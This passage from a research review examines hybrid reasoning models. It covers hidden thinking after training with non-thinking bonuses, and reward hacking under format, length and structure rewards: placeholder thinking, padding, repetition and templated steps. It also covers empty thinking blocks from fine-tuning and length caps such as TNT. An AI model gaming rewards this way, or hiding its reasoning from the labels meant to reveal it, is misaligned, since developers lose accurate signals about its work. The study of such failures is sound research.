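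*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* provides some evidence for a more specific mechanism. It examined attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and found that a few attend strongly to the empty thinking block. Stopping the 5% of heads that attend to it most from reading it moved the original Qwen3-8B's activations 78% of the way to thinking mode, compared with 3% for a random 5% of heads. Replacing the output of one of the strongly attending heads with the trained model's output reproduced 44% of the shift that training had caused. Part of GRPO's effect seems to be to weaken the signal that thinking is already over.

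### Is the remainder new ability?

If counter-steering leaves 17 points of a 29-point gain, Liu and Honavar explicitly decline to credit those 17 points to better direct answering. The points are what their intervention didn't remove, and could come from new skill, leakage along other directions, better formatting, or fewer loops and unfinished responses.

The trained models seem unable to exceed the original model's thinking-mode accuracy, which is one sign that little of the gain is new skill. Steering the best GRPO checkpoint of Qwen3-8B further towards thinking raised its accuracy from 47.2% to 55.3%, just below the original's 55.7% with thinking on. Stronger steering lowered it again.

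*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found the same kind of ceiling by multiplying the weight change that GRPO had produced. When the change was tripled, accuracy on AIME problems reached 72%, compared with 74% for the original model in thinking mode. Larger multiples gave lower accuracy. With the tripled change, 51% of responses contained a closing think tag, although the prompt had already closed the thinking block and the reward didn't depend on the tag. Across all the models with a multiplied change, the tag typically came 91% of the way through the response, compared with 92% in ordinary thinking mode. This is hard to explain unless the training had been moving the model towards its old thinking mode.

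A simpler test needs no access to activations. If training in non-thinking mode taught the model new mathematics, the model should also do better with thinking turned on. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* reports both scores for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three competitions:

| Training | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| GRPO in non-thinking mode | 23.7% | 64.3% |
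| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.0% | 63.0% |
| Self-distillation, thinking teacher | 33.1% | 65.0% |
| Self-distillation, thinking teacher without the reference solution | 44.6% | 65.3% |
| Self-distillation, non-thinking teacher | 19.5% | 64.6% |

Fine-tuning added 31 points with thinking off and none with thinking on. The small gains in the last column may be overstated, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint separately for each kind of test. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) chose its checkpoints by their non-thinking scores and found a similar gain of about 2 points with thinking on. When *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-8B's thinking mode itself, average accuracy fell from 63.5% to 57.8%.

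This test can miss some real learning. A model might learn a shortcut that helps it answer directly but adds nothing in thinking mode, where it would already have found the answer through longer reasoning. But the result is evidence against a broad improvement in mathematical ability.

The self-distillation rows also show that the gain depended on the teacher thinking. A non-thinking teacher produced almost no gain even though it saw the reference solution, while a thinking teacher produced a large gain that was larger still when it didn't see the solution. Models taught by a thinking teacher wrote responses 2.7 to 5.8 times as long as before, and in the most extreme case 69.9% of the non-thinking responses contained a stray closing think tag.

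*Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) describes its Qwen3-8B teacher as non-thinking, yet self-distillation raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 28.5% to 45.0%. This conflicts with *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, where a non-thinking teacher left that score at about 27% and a thinking teacher raised it to 45.1%. Explaining the difference would probably require comparing the two training programs.

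Research on models without a thinking switch also suggests that reinforcement learning mostly reuses reasoning the model already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steered base models and recovered roughly 76% of the accuracy gap between them and versions trained by reinforcement learning. Steering worked less well as a substitute for training on another model's reasoning. According to the paper, this suggests that such training teaches or substantially refines the reasoning itself.

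### The gains are still real

Liu and Honavar concede that the accuracy gains are real, and that training may make existing reasoning more concise even when the gain depends on leakage. Their GRPO runs capped responses at 8,192 tokens, so the model had to answer within that limit to earn the reward.

The paper's own figures support the concession quite strongly. Between steps 200 and 500, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 44.7% to 47.2% while its average response shrank from 12,583 tokens to 9,293. The final model achieved 85% of the original's thinking-mode accuracy with 52% of the tokens. The view that training unlocks latent ability is sensible in this respect, since a user who wants to solve hard problems with fewer tokens may be happy with that result whether or not the method improved "non-thinking".

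The result isn't a cheaper direct answer, though. It is better described as a shorter thinking mode with the wrong label.

### What to ask of a better non-thinking score

A paper that reports only a higher non-thinking score doesn't show whether its method taught the model anything or just made it think again. The easiest improvement is to report response lengths as well. The Kaitchup, an AI newsletter, found that models sold as non-thinking vary widely in how many tokens they need for AIME problems, and warns that comparing their accuracy alone is misleading.

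The comparison should also include the original model's thinking mode, preferably at the same number of tokens. Ichihara and colleagues cut saved responses off at various token limits to compare ordinary self-distillation with their own variant, in which the teacher sees the solution to a different problem, but they leave out thinking mode. The variant raised Qwen3-8B's AIME 2024 score to 55.8%, with longer responses than ordinary self-distillation produced. The original model scores about 75% on that test with thinking on, so including it would show whether the variant improves on thinking at a given token budget. For a fair comparison, the original model would need a chance to answer at the limit, because a response cut off inside a thinking block has no final answer and counts as wrong.

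If the weights are available, researchers can also test the trained model with thinking on and run a counter-steering audit. Nobody seems to have done this audit on a model trained with a label bonus, and there is no good reason to expect Liu and Honavar's percentages to hold for AutoThink or AdaptThink. Those methods also train the model to choose its mode, so an audit would have to distinguish the accuracy gained by choosing modes better from the accuracy gained by hidden thinking. One way to do this would be to force the non-thinking label on every question before and after training.

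## Do rewards for visible effort produce thinking with no reasoning in it?

Rewards for visible effort can produce empty thinking, but the incentive is weaker than the one behind hidden thinking. Researchers who rewarded models for the format, length or structure of their reasoning have found placeholder text, repetition and step-by-step layouts with no real reasoning in them. Nobody seems to have published a rate of empty thinking to compare with the figures for hidden thinking. Most of the evidence comes from models without a non-thinking mode. The main exceptions are two reward experiments and one fine-tuning experiment on Qwen3 models, which are hybrids.

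The incentive to produce empty thinking is weaker than the incentive to hide reasoning, because empty thinking lowers accuracy. Under a label bonus, which rewards less visible thinking, a model can reason after the closing tag and still earn the reward for a correct answer. A model that pads its thinking block and then answers directly loses any accuracy the reasoning would have added.

Suppose again that the model is right with probability p when it reasons and q when it doesn't, and that a correct answer earns 1. Let E be the extra reward for visible effort. Real thinking then has an expected reward of p + E(real), and empty thinking q + E(empty). Empty thinking comes out ahead only if

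$$E(\text{empty}) - E(\text{real}) > p - q$$

Padding raises the total reward only if it adds more reward than the drop in accuracy takes away. How easily it can do that depends on what the reward program checks.

| What the program checks | Typical rule | Cheapest way to satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A point if both think tags are present and in order | A few words of placeholder text between the tags |
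| Length | More reward for more tokens | Repeating text up to the token limit |
| Structure | Credit for step words, numbered lists or separate lines | A short template with the right words and numbers |

### Format rewards and placeholder text

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the format reward, which the model earns for using the thinking tags, the same weight as the accuracy reward. A placeholder between the tags earns as much format reward as a page of careful reasoning. Real reasoning therefore earns more total reward whenever it improves accuracy, but on questions where it doesn't help yet, the model loses no reward by writing a placeholder.

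Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *Logic-RL* when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which isn't a hybrid model, on "knights and knaves" puzzles. In these puzzles, some characters always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which. The model received 1 point for correct formatting or −1 for incorrect formatting, and 2 points for a right answer or −1.5 for a wrong but readable one.

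Under their early formatting rules, they consistently saw the model cheat. Sometimes it repeated the question inside the thinking block, or wrote phrases such as "thinking process here" instead of thinking. The model seems to have copied that phrase almost word for word from the published prompt, which shows the required layout with "reasoning process here" between the think tags.

Placeholder thinking may survive training for a while because it loses little reward on hard puzzles. With correct formatting, the expected reward for real thinking exceeds that for a placeholder by 3.5(p − q), where p and q are the respective chances of a correct answer. Before training, the model solved 40% of three-person puzzles but only 2% of seven-person ones. Even if all the seven-person successes depended on reasoning, a placeholder would lose an average of only 0.07 of a possible 3 points on those puzzles.

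Xie and colleagues also list the reverse problem, in which the model puts its reasoning inside the answer tags. Here too, the model misplaced its reasoning even though the reward had no label bonus.

Xie and colleagues responded by tightening the rules. Each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, and the thinking had to include "genuine reasoning". A program can check the tags by pattern matching, but the description of the reward doesn't include a method for detecting genuine reasoning. Still, the model's average accuracy on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89%, and its responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first thousand steps. They call the final reward "nearly unhackable", which may be true of these puzzles, but they don't report how common each hack was before or after the changes.

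Another remedy is to make the rewards depend on each other. *SAIL-RL* (2025) trains models that take images as well as text to decide whether a question needs thinking, so its setting is close to that of a hybrid model. Its reward is

$$R = \alpha \,(R_{\text{judge}} \times R_{\text{think}} \times R_{\text{answer}}) + (1 - \alpha)\, R_{\text{format}}$$

R_judge scores the decision whether to think, R_think scores the quality of the thinking, and R_answer scores the answer. The three scores are multiplied, so if the model chooses to think and then writes an empty or irrelevant block, R_think is 0 and the product is 0, even if the answer is right. If the scores were added instead, the response would keep R_judge and R_answer. It still gets the format reward, which is not part of the product.

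The outcome then depends on how accurately R_think detects reasoning, and a model can exploit a scorer too. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) gives an example from before the first R1 model. When a learned model scored the intermediate steps, the language model being trained produced nonsensical text or unnecessary steps. Limiting how much reward the steps could accumulate reduced the problem.

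### Length rewards and repetition

One reason to reward length, even though reasoning models already write too much, is that correct responses tend to be shorter. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), the 1.5-billion-weight distilled DeepSeek model averaged 6,987 tokens when right on AIME 2024 and 13,401 when wrong. The researchers worried that a correctness reward would therefore teach a model to write and explore less, so they tried several ways of encouraging length. They warn that models can exploit rewards biased towards length.

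*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a simple length reward, r = y + L/L_max, where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, L is the length of the reasoning and L_max is the limit of 6,144 tokens. The table applies this formula to an invented question with p = 0.8 and q = 0.4.

| Response | Chance of being right | Tokens | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real thinking | 0.8 | 2,000 | 1.13 |
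| Padding, then a direct answer | 0.4 | 6,000 | 1.38 |
| Real thinking, then padding | 0.8 | 6,000 | **1.78** |
| Cut off at the limit with no answer | 0 | 6,144 | 1.00 |

Padding alone earns more reward here than reasoning without padding, although it halves the accuracy. Reasoning and then padding earns the most, so a length reward should produce bloated thinking more often than empty thinking. The last row is also alarming, because a response that never reaches an answer earns nearly as much as reasoning without padding.

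The experiments fit this fairly well. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights. These are hybrid models, though the response lengths suggest that the experiments used thinking mode throughout. Under the length reward, responses quickly grew towards the limit, and the share with a readable final answer fell to about 35% for the smallest model and 40% for the largest. Among responses that did contain an answer, accuracy hardly changed, so the models were still reasoning, but the extra tokens didn't improve their reasoning.

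To find out what the extra text was, He and colleagues counted sentences containing words typical of repetitive reasoning, such as rechecking a calculation the model had already verified. From training steps 1–15 to steps 31–45, the share of these sentences rose on average in all three models, and it tended to rise more on questions where the responses had grown more.

This is reasonable evidence of repetition, but he and colleagues chose the words by reading responses from the later, unstable part of training, so the list will tend to have more matches there whatever the model is doing. They acknowledge that the same words can also appear in useful checking, so they report the change in frequency rather than the frequency itself.

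Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, had found something similar with a more carefully designed reward. They started from Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on another model's long reasoning, so this was not a hybrid model either. Their "cosine reward" always scored correct responses above wrong ones. It gave higher scores to shorter correct responses and to longer wrong ones, the latter to encourage the model to keep trying when it was stuck.

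When the model can't solve a question, it can raise its reward only by writing a longer response. With enough training, the model lengthened its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. The pressure to write more was greatest when training accuracy was low, as expected from this reward.

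A penalty on repeated n-grams (runs of n consecutive tokens that have already appeared in the response) fixed much of this. It worked best when it was applied to the repeated tokens themselves, probably because the model could then learn which part of a long response caused the penalty. The resulting model wrote shorter reasoning and did better on the benchmarks. An n-gram penalty mostly catches verbatim repetition, though, so a model that rechecks the same sum in different words each time could avoid it.

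He and colleagues' remedy is to reward length only where it seems to help. For each question, they sort 16 sampled responses by length and compare the accuracy of the longer eight with that of the shorter eight. Longer responses earn extra reward if the longer half is more accurate and lose reward if the shorter half is. If the halves tie, length doesn't affect the reward.

Qwen3-8B trained this way averaged 59.6% on four mathematics benchmarks with 7,707 tokens per response, compared with 58.6% and 8,371 tokens under ordinary GRPO. The 4-billion-weight model improved more, scoring 57.4% compared with 54.8%. The method removes the incentive to pad on questions where longer answers aren't helping, but on the remaining questions each extra token still earns the same reward whatever it contains.

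### Rewards for looking organised

A structure reward is an attempt to measure reasoning by its appearance. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, tried one while training Qwen3 models to answer multiple-choice medical questions. Their "thinking quality" score had three parts:

- 50% for a reasoning trace of more than 20 characters
- 30% for step words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally"
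- 20% for numbered lists

A repetition penalty was applied to the total. This invented thinking block has every feature on the list and would fit any question in the test: "1. First, consider the patient. 2. Then, consider the options. 3. Therefore, one option is best. 4. Finally, choose it."

Kansal and Jha report that the score made the output more readable at first but often led to reward hacking, with unhelpful reasoning chains. In their ablation on Qwen3-8B, the fine-tuned model scored 70.9% before reinforcement learning. It scored 55.2% after training with all their rewards at once, including thinking quality, and 79.5% after training with a reward for correct answers alone.

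The thinking-quality score may not be the only cause of the collapse. The combined run also rewarded similarity to an expert's reasoning, and one combination without thinking quality fell to 68.0%. When Kansal and Jha trained the original model without fine-tuning it first, adding all the rewards made little difference, and with 10,000 examples the combined rewards did slightly better than correctness alone (68.4% compared with 67.6%). The published comparisons don't include a run that rewarded only correctness and thinking quality, which would settle the question.

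GRPO may have made things worse. It divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so a small bonus can have a large effect when the responses are otherwise equal. Suppose four responses are all correct, and two of them earn an extra 0.2 for a numbered list. The rewards are 1.2, 1.2, 1 and 1, with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1, and they depend only on whether a response earned the bonus for a list.

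Kansal and Jha sampled two responses per question. The higher-scoring response gets +1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference in reward, so one extra "therefore" can produce as strong an update as the difference between a right and a wrong diagnosis. This applies to any small extra reward under standard GRPO, and it is a good reason to doubt the argument that a structure reward is harmless because its weight is low.

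Kansal and Jha's better reward was based on content specific to the question. They had generated each question from a chain of medical facts, so they knew which diseases, drugs and symptoms the reasoning ought to mention. The reward depended on how many of these appeared in the trace, with extra credit for at least two, so the generic template wouldn't earn much. A model could in principle list the right terms without connecting them, but it would first have to work out which terms were right. The model scored 82.2% when trained with this reward and a heavy penalty for wrong answers, compared with 79.5% with the penalty but not this reward.

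Rewarding particular words is even less promising. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in 6,023 responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model, which isn't a hybrid, wrong responses contained twice as many words like "wait" and "however" as correct ones. Hard questions would produce that pattern even if the words did no harm. But when Ding and colleagues suppressed the words during generation, the model lost little accuracy on MATH500 and saved about 1,000 tokens per response.

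They also found that inserting one "wait" into a response that had none made further ones about 100 times as likely over the next 20 tokens, so a reward for reasoning markers would be very easy to collect.

Xie and colleagues found that their model's responses scored much higher when they contained "re-evaluate" and lower when they contained "reevaluate", although the two spellings mean the same thing. They suggest that the model is more familiar with the hyphenated spelling because it saw it more often in its early training.

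### A structure reward that wasn't padded

The best counter-evidence comes from a reward that looks very easy to exploit. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026), in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model write 50 reward functions and used each to train Llama 3.2 3B, which isn't a hybrid model. Every run also included the same three basic rewards for formatting and correct answers. The most successful of the 50 scored only the number of lines in the thinking block, giving +3.0 for three or more, +2.0 for two, +1.0 for one and −1.0 for none.

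The model trained with the additional reward got 64.9% of GSM8K's test questions right, compared with 43.8% for the basic rewards alone. Some of this gain may come from better formatting, since a correct answer in the wrong tags counted as wrong. In another run, accepting such answers raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7%.

Ahmadi and colleagues then checked for padding:

| | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
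|---|---|---|
| Average lines of thinking | 6.47 | 5.51 |
| Share of lines with an arithmetic step | 63% | 51% |

The model's thinking averaged 6.13 lines overall, twice as many as the reward required. Correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic than incorrect ones. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't padding its thinking with empty lines.

That conclusion is safe, partly because the published code ignores blank lines, so padding with them would never have earned a reward. Filler sentences would have earned one, but more than half of all lines contained a calculation, which is better evidence against that kind of padding. It would help to know how many lines the model wrote when trained without the line reward. Ahmadi and colleagues say that their check doesn't rule out subtler hacks.

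The reward was probably safe because of its shape. It stops increasing at three lines, and an ordinary solution to a grade-school word problem takes at least that many, so real reasoning already earns the full amount. E(real) therefore equals E(empty), and padding adds no reward. Correct answers were also worth 4.5 points more than wrong ones, so a model that gave up reasoning would have lost a lot of reward. The medical structure score, by contrast, could keep rising as a response added step words and list numbers, at least up to a point. Training was also short, at 500 steps with an effective batch size of four, and Yeo and colleagues saw repetition only after enough training.

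The same search produced a much clearer case of empty thinking, caused by a reward for *less* visible effort. One function gave +5 for a correct answer with no more than 30 words of thinking. Because the basic rewards still gave points for the tags, the model kept the thinking block but wrote almost nothing in it, then gave an arbitrary number. Its accuracy fell to 3.0%. Ahmadi and colleagues think the large bonus dominated training before the model had learned to solve the problems.

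The most important case for hybrid models is one in which the model chooses its mode and gets extra reward for thinking. None of these experiments tested it, and no others seem to have. The Qwen3 studies rewarded effort within the thinking block but didn't measure how the reward affected the choice of mode. A hybrid model might be more prone to empty thinking because it has already learned to produce an empty block, or less prone because a program can easily detect a blank block and withhold the reward.

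### Empty blocks that no reward caused

Empty thinking blocks can appear without reward hacking. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) produced many of them by fine-tuning four reasoning models, without any reward, on chemistry questions with explained answers but no separate reasoning. Most fine-tuning datasets have this format. Only one of the models, Qwen3-8B, is a hybrid of the kind discussed here. The others were OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, Olmo-3-7B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

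Twist and colleagues call a thinking block valid if it is complete, contains some text and can be separated from the answer. Otherwise it is empty, missing or truncated. They tried two ways of formatting the training examples, with an empty thinking block before each answer and with no block at all. On new chemistry questions, the share of valid blocks after training was:

| Model | Trained with an empty block | Trained with no block |
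|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 71% | 0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60% | about 60% |

Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept improving at chemistry, reaching 50% to 57% accuracy, so anyone looking only at the scores would have thought the fine-tuning had gone well. Olmo failed differently, with most of its invalid blocks truncated rather than empty.

The damage spread to other subjects. After training with empty blocks, Qwen3-8B produced a valid thinking block on only 60% of GSM8K questions and got 80% right overall. When it did think, it was right 98% of the time, so it could still reason well. These figures imply that it was right on only about 53% of the questions where it didn't think.

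A simple explanation for Qwen3-8B is that training on thousands of examples with empty thinking blocks taught it to use non-thinking mode, which it represents with an empty block. This fits the finding that it kept more of its thinking on GSM8K when the examples had no block at all. But it can't fully explain the results, because the model's thinking on chemistry questions disappeared under both formats.

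The remedy is loss masking. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model predicts each token of the example and training adjusts the weights to make the right token more likely. If every example has an empty block, one of the things the model learns to predict is a closing think tag straight after the opening one. Masking leaves the block in the example but removes it from the calculation:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(y_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

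Here y_t is the token at position t, and m_t is 0 for tokens in the empty block and 1 for tokens in the answer. The model still learns to give the right answer, but it gets no credit for leaving the block empty.

With masking, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B kept nearly all their thinking on mathematics and code, and far more of it on chemistry than before. Qwen3-8B lost some chemistry accuracy, however, peaking at 44% to 47%, compared with 55% when Twist and colleagues instead added reasoning written by GPT-5 mini to the examples. For Olmo, adding that reasoning reduced valid thinking on GSM8K to 22%, compared with 69% under the better of two masking methods.

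Masking is a sensible default for fine-tuning a reasoning model on ordinary data because it needs no extra text and little extra work. However, it only keeps the model writing in the thinking block, and a block containing "thinking process here" would also pass the test for validity.

### Does the text in the block do anything?

A more direct way to detect empty thinking is to replace the contents of the thinking block and see whether the result changes. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) does this with image generators that write out reasoning before they draw. The method is useful here, although these aren't hybrid text models.

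The main test used BAGEL, a model that handles text and images and has an optional thinking mode. The prompts described something without naming it, so the model had to work out what to draw. For "a bird embodying French heritage", it once decided on a spaniel in a palace. Xu and colleagues kept the prompt, settings and random seeds the same and changed only the thinking block. Another model scored each picture from 0 to 2.

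| Contents of the thinking block | Average words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.88 |
| General photography advice of matching length | 139 | 0.83 |
| One sentence from an unrelated language model | 30 | 1.24 |
| The model's own reasoning | 131 | 1.27 |

The model's own reasoning clearly improved its results, and length didn't explain the gain, because filler of about the same length did no better than an empty block and possibly a little worse. On two other image generators, filler lowered the score by 0.10 and 0.15, while the models' own reasoning raised it by 0.27 and 0.18.

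The 30-word sentence did about as well as 131 words of reasoning, so the image generator could do without much of that reasoning. Xu and colleagues are clear that this doesn't make reasoning unnecessary. Something still had to work out what the prompt meant, and the test measures only how much the finished text helps the image generator.

The same test should work on a text model whose thinking looks padded:

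1. Let the model answer a set of questions with thinking on, and save the thinking blocks.
2. Replace each block with text of the same length that has nothing to do with the question, and have the model write a new solution part.
3. Repeat this with an empty block.
4. Compare the three accuracies.

If the model does no better with its own thinking than with filler, the thinking wasn't contributing to its answers.

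Two precautions matter for hybrid models. The first is to choose questions that the model usually gets wrong without thinking. Xu and colleagues found that reasoning added nothing to prompts the image generator could already handle (−0.07, with a standard error of 0.07), and a text model's good reasoning would look just as useless on easy arithmetic. The second is to check the new solution parts for length and signs of reasoning. A text model given filler in its thinking block can reason in the solution part instead and still get the right answer, and its original thinking would then be wrongly classified as empty.

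## Do length limits stop hidden thinking?

Length limits greatly reduced hidden thinking in the few experiments that tried them. In the ablation by Gan and colleagues, marker words appeared in 5.1% of non-thinking responses with TNT's length cap and in 94.2% without it. After SmolLM3's non-thinking mode started producing long chains of thought, Hugging Face used a length penalty to curb them. But these limits depend only on the length of a response, so a model can still earn the reward by reasoning briefly.

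### One cap for every question

The simplest design sets one maximum length, L, for all non-thinking responses. A response that hits the maximum before giving its answer counts as wrong. If |y| is the number of tokens in response y, the correctness reward becomes:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ is correct and } |y| \le L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gan and colleagues say that AdaptThink has a cap like this, lower than its limit for thinking responses, but they don't give the number. The AdaptThink paper describes only a general training limit of 16,000 tokens, so the lower cap may be a setting in the released code.

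Zhang and colleagues report fairly low rates of hidden thinking for AdaptThink. After training, marker words appeared in 7.9% of the smaller model's non-thinking responses, down from 8.2%, and in 4.2% of the 7-billion-weight model's, up from 0.9%. Gan and colleagues, who tested mostly harder problems, found a higher rate of marker words with AdaptThink than with TNT, and they attribute the difference to AdaptThink's uniform cap. They argue that no single value of L suits both easy and hard questions.

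Zhang and colleagues' average response lengths for the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model support that argument:

| Test set | Non-thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 280 tokens | 978 tokens |
| AIME 2024 (olympiad-level problems) | 2,190 tokens | 12,073 tokens |

A typical thinking-mode response to a grade-school problem from GSM8K is less than half as long as a typical direct answer to an AIME problem. A cap of 2,200 tokens would therefore leave plenty of room to hide a full chain of thought on GSM8K, where thinking raises this model's accuracy from 69.8% to 79.0%. A cap of 900 tokens would cut off many of those chains, but also many direct answers on AIME.

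### A penalty that grows with length

A training program can also lower the reward gradually as a response nears the limit. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a widely used version called the soft overlong punishment:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

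L_max is the limit, and L_cache is the width of the zone below it in which the penalty grows. *DAPO* set these to 20,480 and 4,096 tokens. A response of up to 16,384 tokens lost nothing, one of 18,432 tokens lost 0.5 points, and one of 20,480 tokens lost a full point. The penalty only affects answers that come close to the limit or pass it. *FLOORA* (2026), which uses the same penalty to train a model that designs floor plans, points out that it doesn't reward shorter answers.

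The penalty is added to the correctness reward, so its effect depends on that reward's scale. *DAPO* scored answers +1 or −1, but many programs use 1 or 0, which halves the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) therefore halves the penalty when it uses the 1-or-0 scale.

Suppose that L_max is 3,000 tokens and L_cache is 1,000, and that a model is right 80% of the time when it reasons and 40% when it answers directly. On the 1-or-0 scale, reasoning adds 0.4 to the expected reward, so it is worthwhile until the penalty reaches 0.4, at 2,400 tokens. On the +1-or-−1 scale, it adds 0.8, so it is worthwhile up to 2,800 tokens. On either scale, hidden thinking incurs no penalty if the response stays below 2,000 tokens.

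### SmolLM3 with the penalty

*DAPO* used the penalty to stabilise training of an ordinary reasoning model. Hugging Face applied it to SmolLM3's non-thinking mode and tried limits from about 1,500 to 4,000 tokens in steps of 512. Tighter limits kept responses shorter but lowered the average reward.

Limits between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens significantly improved accuracy on AIME 2025 while controlling response length. The best compromise was 2,500 to 3,000 tokens. At those limits, GRPO nearly doubled the accuracy the model had reached through earlier training on pairs of better and worse responses.

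This is a good practical result, but the hidden thinking may not have stopped. The median non-thinking response was about 2,000 tokens before this training, so the best limits left room for responses to grow by a quarter to a half. Hugging Face compared response lengths before and after training but didn't report how many responses still contained "Wait". Some of the extra accuracy could come from a shorter version of the same reasoning.

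Hugging Face next tried to train both modes together but hasn't managed to do so reliably. Each mode needs its own penalty, because thinking responses were typically eight times as long as non-thinking ones. The two penalties interacted, which made training unstable. Hugging Face thinks the same difficulty led developers such as Qwen's to release separate thinking and non-thinking models.

*AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports mode collapse in a model that chooses whether to think. During reinforcement learning, the model rapidly stopped thinking on all questions, however complex. The paper attributes this to length averaging, which favours short responses and so favours non-thinking mode. Joint training can therefore collapse into one mode even if the lengths of both modes are under control.

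### How TNT sets a cap for each question

TNT sets a separate limit for each question, based on the length of the solution part when the model answers that question with thinking. Gan and colleagues assume that a real non-thinking response should be about as long.

For each question in a training batch, TNT works as follows:

1. Sample several responses to the question. TNT uses AutoThink's ellipsis prompt, so that some responses skip the thinking block.
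2. Label each response thinking or non-thinking by its first token.
3. In each thinking response, count the tokens after the closing tag.
4. Average these counts and double the result. This is the cap for the question. If there are no thinking responses, the cap is 1,000 tokens.
5. Score all the responses, giving −2 to any non-thinking response longer than the cap.
6. Update the model with GRPO.

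With T_x for the set of thinking responses to question x, and h(y) for the length of the solution part of response y, the cap is:

$$L_x = \begin{cases} 2 \times \dfrac{1}{|T_x|} \displaystyle\sum_{y \in T_x} h(y) & \text{if there are any thinking responses} \\ 1{,}000 & \text{if there are none} \end{cases}$$

The doubling leaves a margin for honest variation. Without it, a direct answer one token longer than the average solution would count as cheating.

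The other rewards are the same as in AutoThink's basic version:

| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking, within the cap | 2 | −1 |
| Non-thinking, over the cap | −2 | −2 |

The nested-fraction problem shows how TNT's cap differs from a uniform one. The original model wrote 1,342 tokens of thinking and a 479-token solution. If it had put all of this after an early closing tag, the response would have been 1,821 tokens long. The table assumes that the 479-token solution is the only one sampled, so TNT's cap is 2 × 479 = 958 tokens.

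| Non-thinking response | Length | Uniform cap of 2,000 | TNT's cap of 958 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chain of thought, then the solution | 1,821 | Passes and earns 2 | Over the cap, −2 |
| The TNT model's direct answer | 579 | Passes and earns 2 | Passes and earns 2 |

The penalty reverses the effect of a GRPO update. In the earlier example of four sampled responses, the correct one with hidden thinking had the highest advantage under the plain label bonus, +1.34. If that response exceeds TNT's cap, its reward drops from 2 to −2 and its advantage to −1.34. The advantage of the correct response with open thinking rises from +0.45 to +1.34, and even the wrong one with open thinking gets +0.45.

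A model trained with TNT can therefore move its reasoning into the thinking block and still earn 1 point for a correct answer. SmolLM3 didn't have this option when it trained only in non-thinking mode.

### TNT's results

Gan and colleagues trained three models with TNT and tested them on the same five sets of math problems as the models compared earlier. DeepScaleR-1.5B is a version of the small distilled DeepSeek model that had already undergone further reinforcement learning on math.

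| Starting model | Accuracy, before → after | Average tokens, before → after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled DeepSeek, 1.5B | 37.0% → 41.0% | 12,736 → 5,893 | 54% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.0% → 43.5% | 6,612 → 3,908 | 41% |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 7B | 53.0% → 54.2% | 9,833 → 4,760 | 52% |

These results are strong compared with those of AutoThink and AdaptThink. On the smallest model, AutoThink's last stage reached 40.0% with 6,352 tokens, and the AdaptThink model closest to TNT in token use (5,849) scored 38.1%. On DeepScaleR, AutoThink's second stage was slightly more accurate than TNT, at 43.7%, but used 6,535 tokens.

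TNT also saved tokens outside mathematics, although all its training problems were mathematical. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, the small model scored 36.9% with 17,343 tokens before training and 35.9% with 8,803 tokens after. The difference in accuracy is two questions if the model tried each question once.

Gan and colleagues rank TNT first on GPQA Diamond, with a score of 0.38, by "token efficiency", which is accuracy divided by the square root of the token count. But this measure favors short answers considerably. Thinkless scores 0.37 with an accuracy of 28.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

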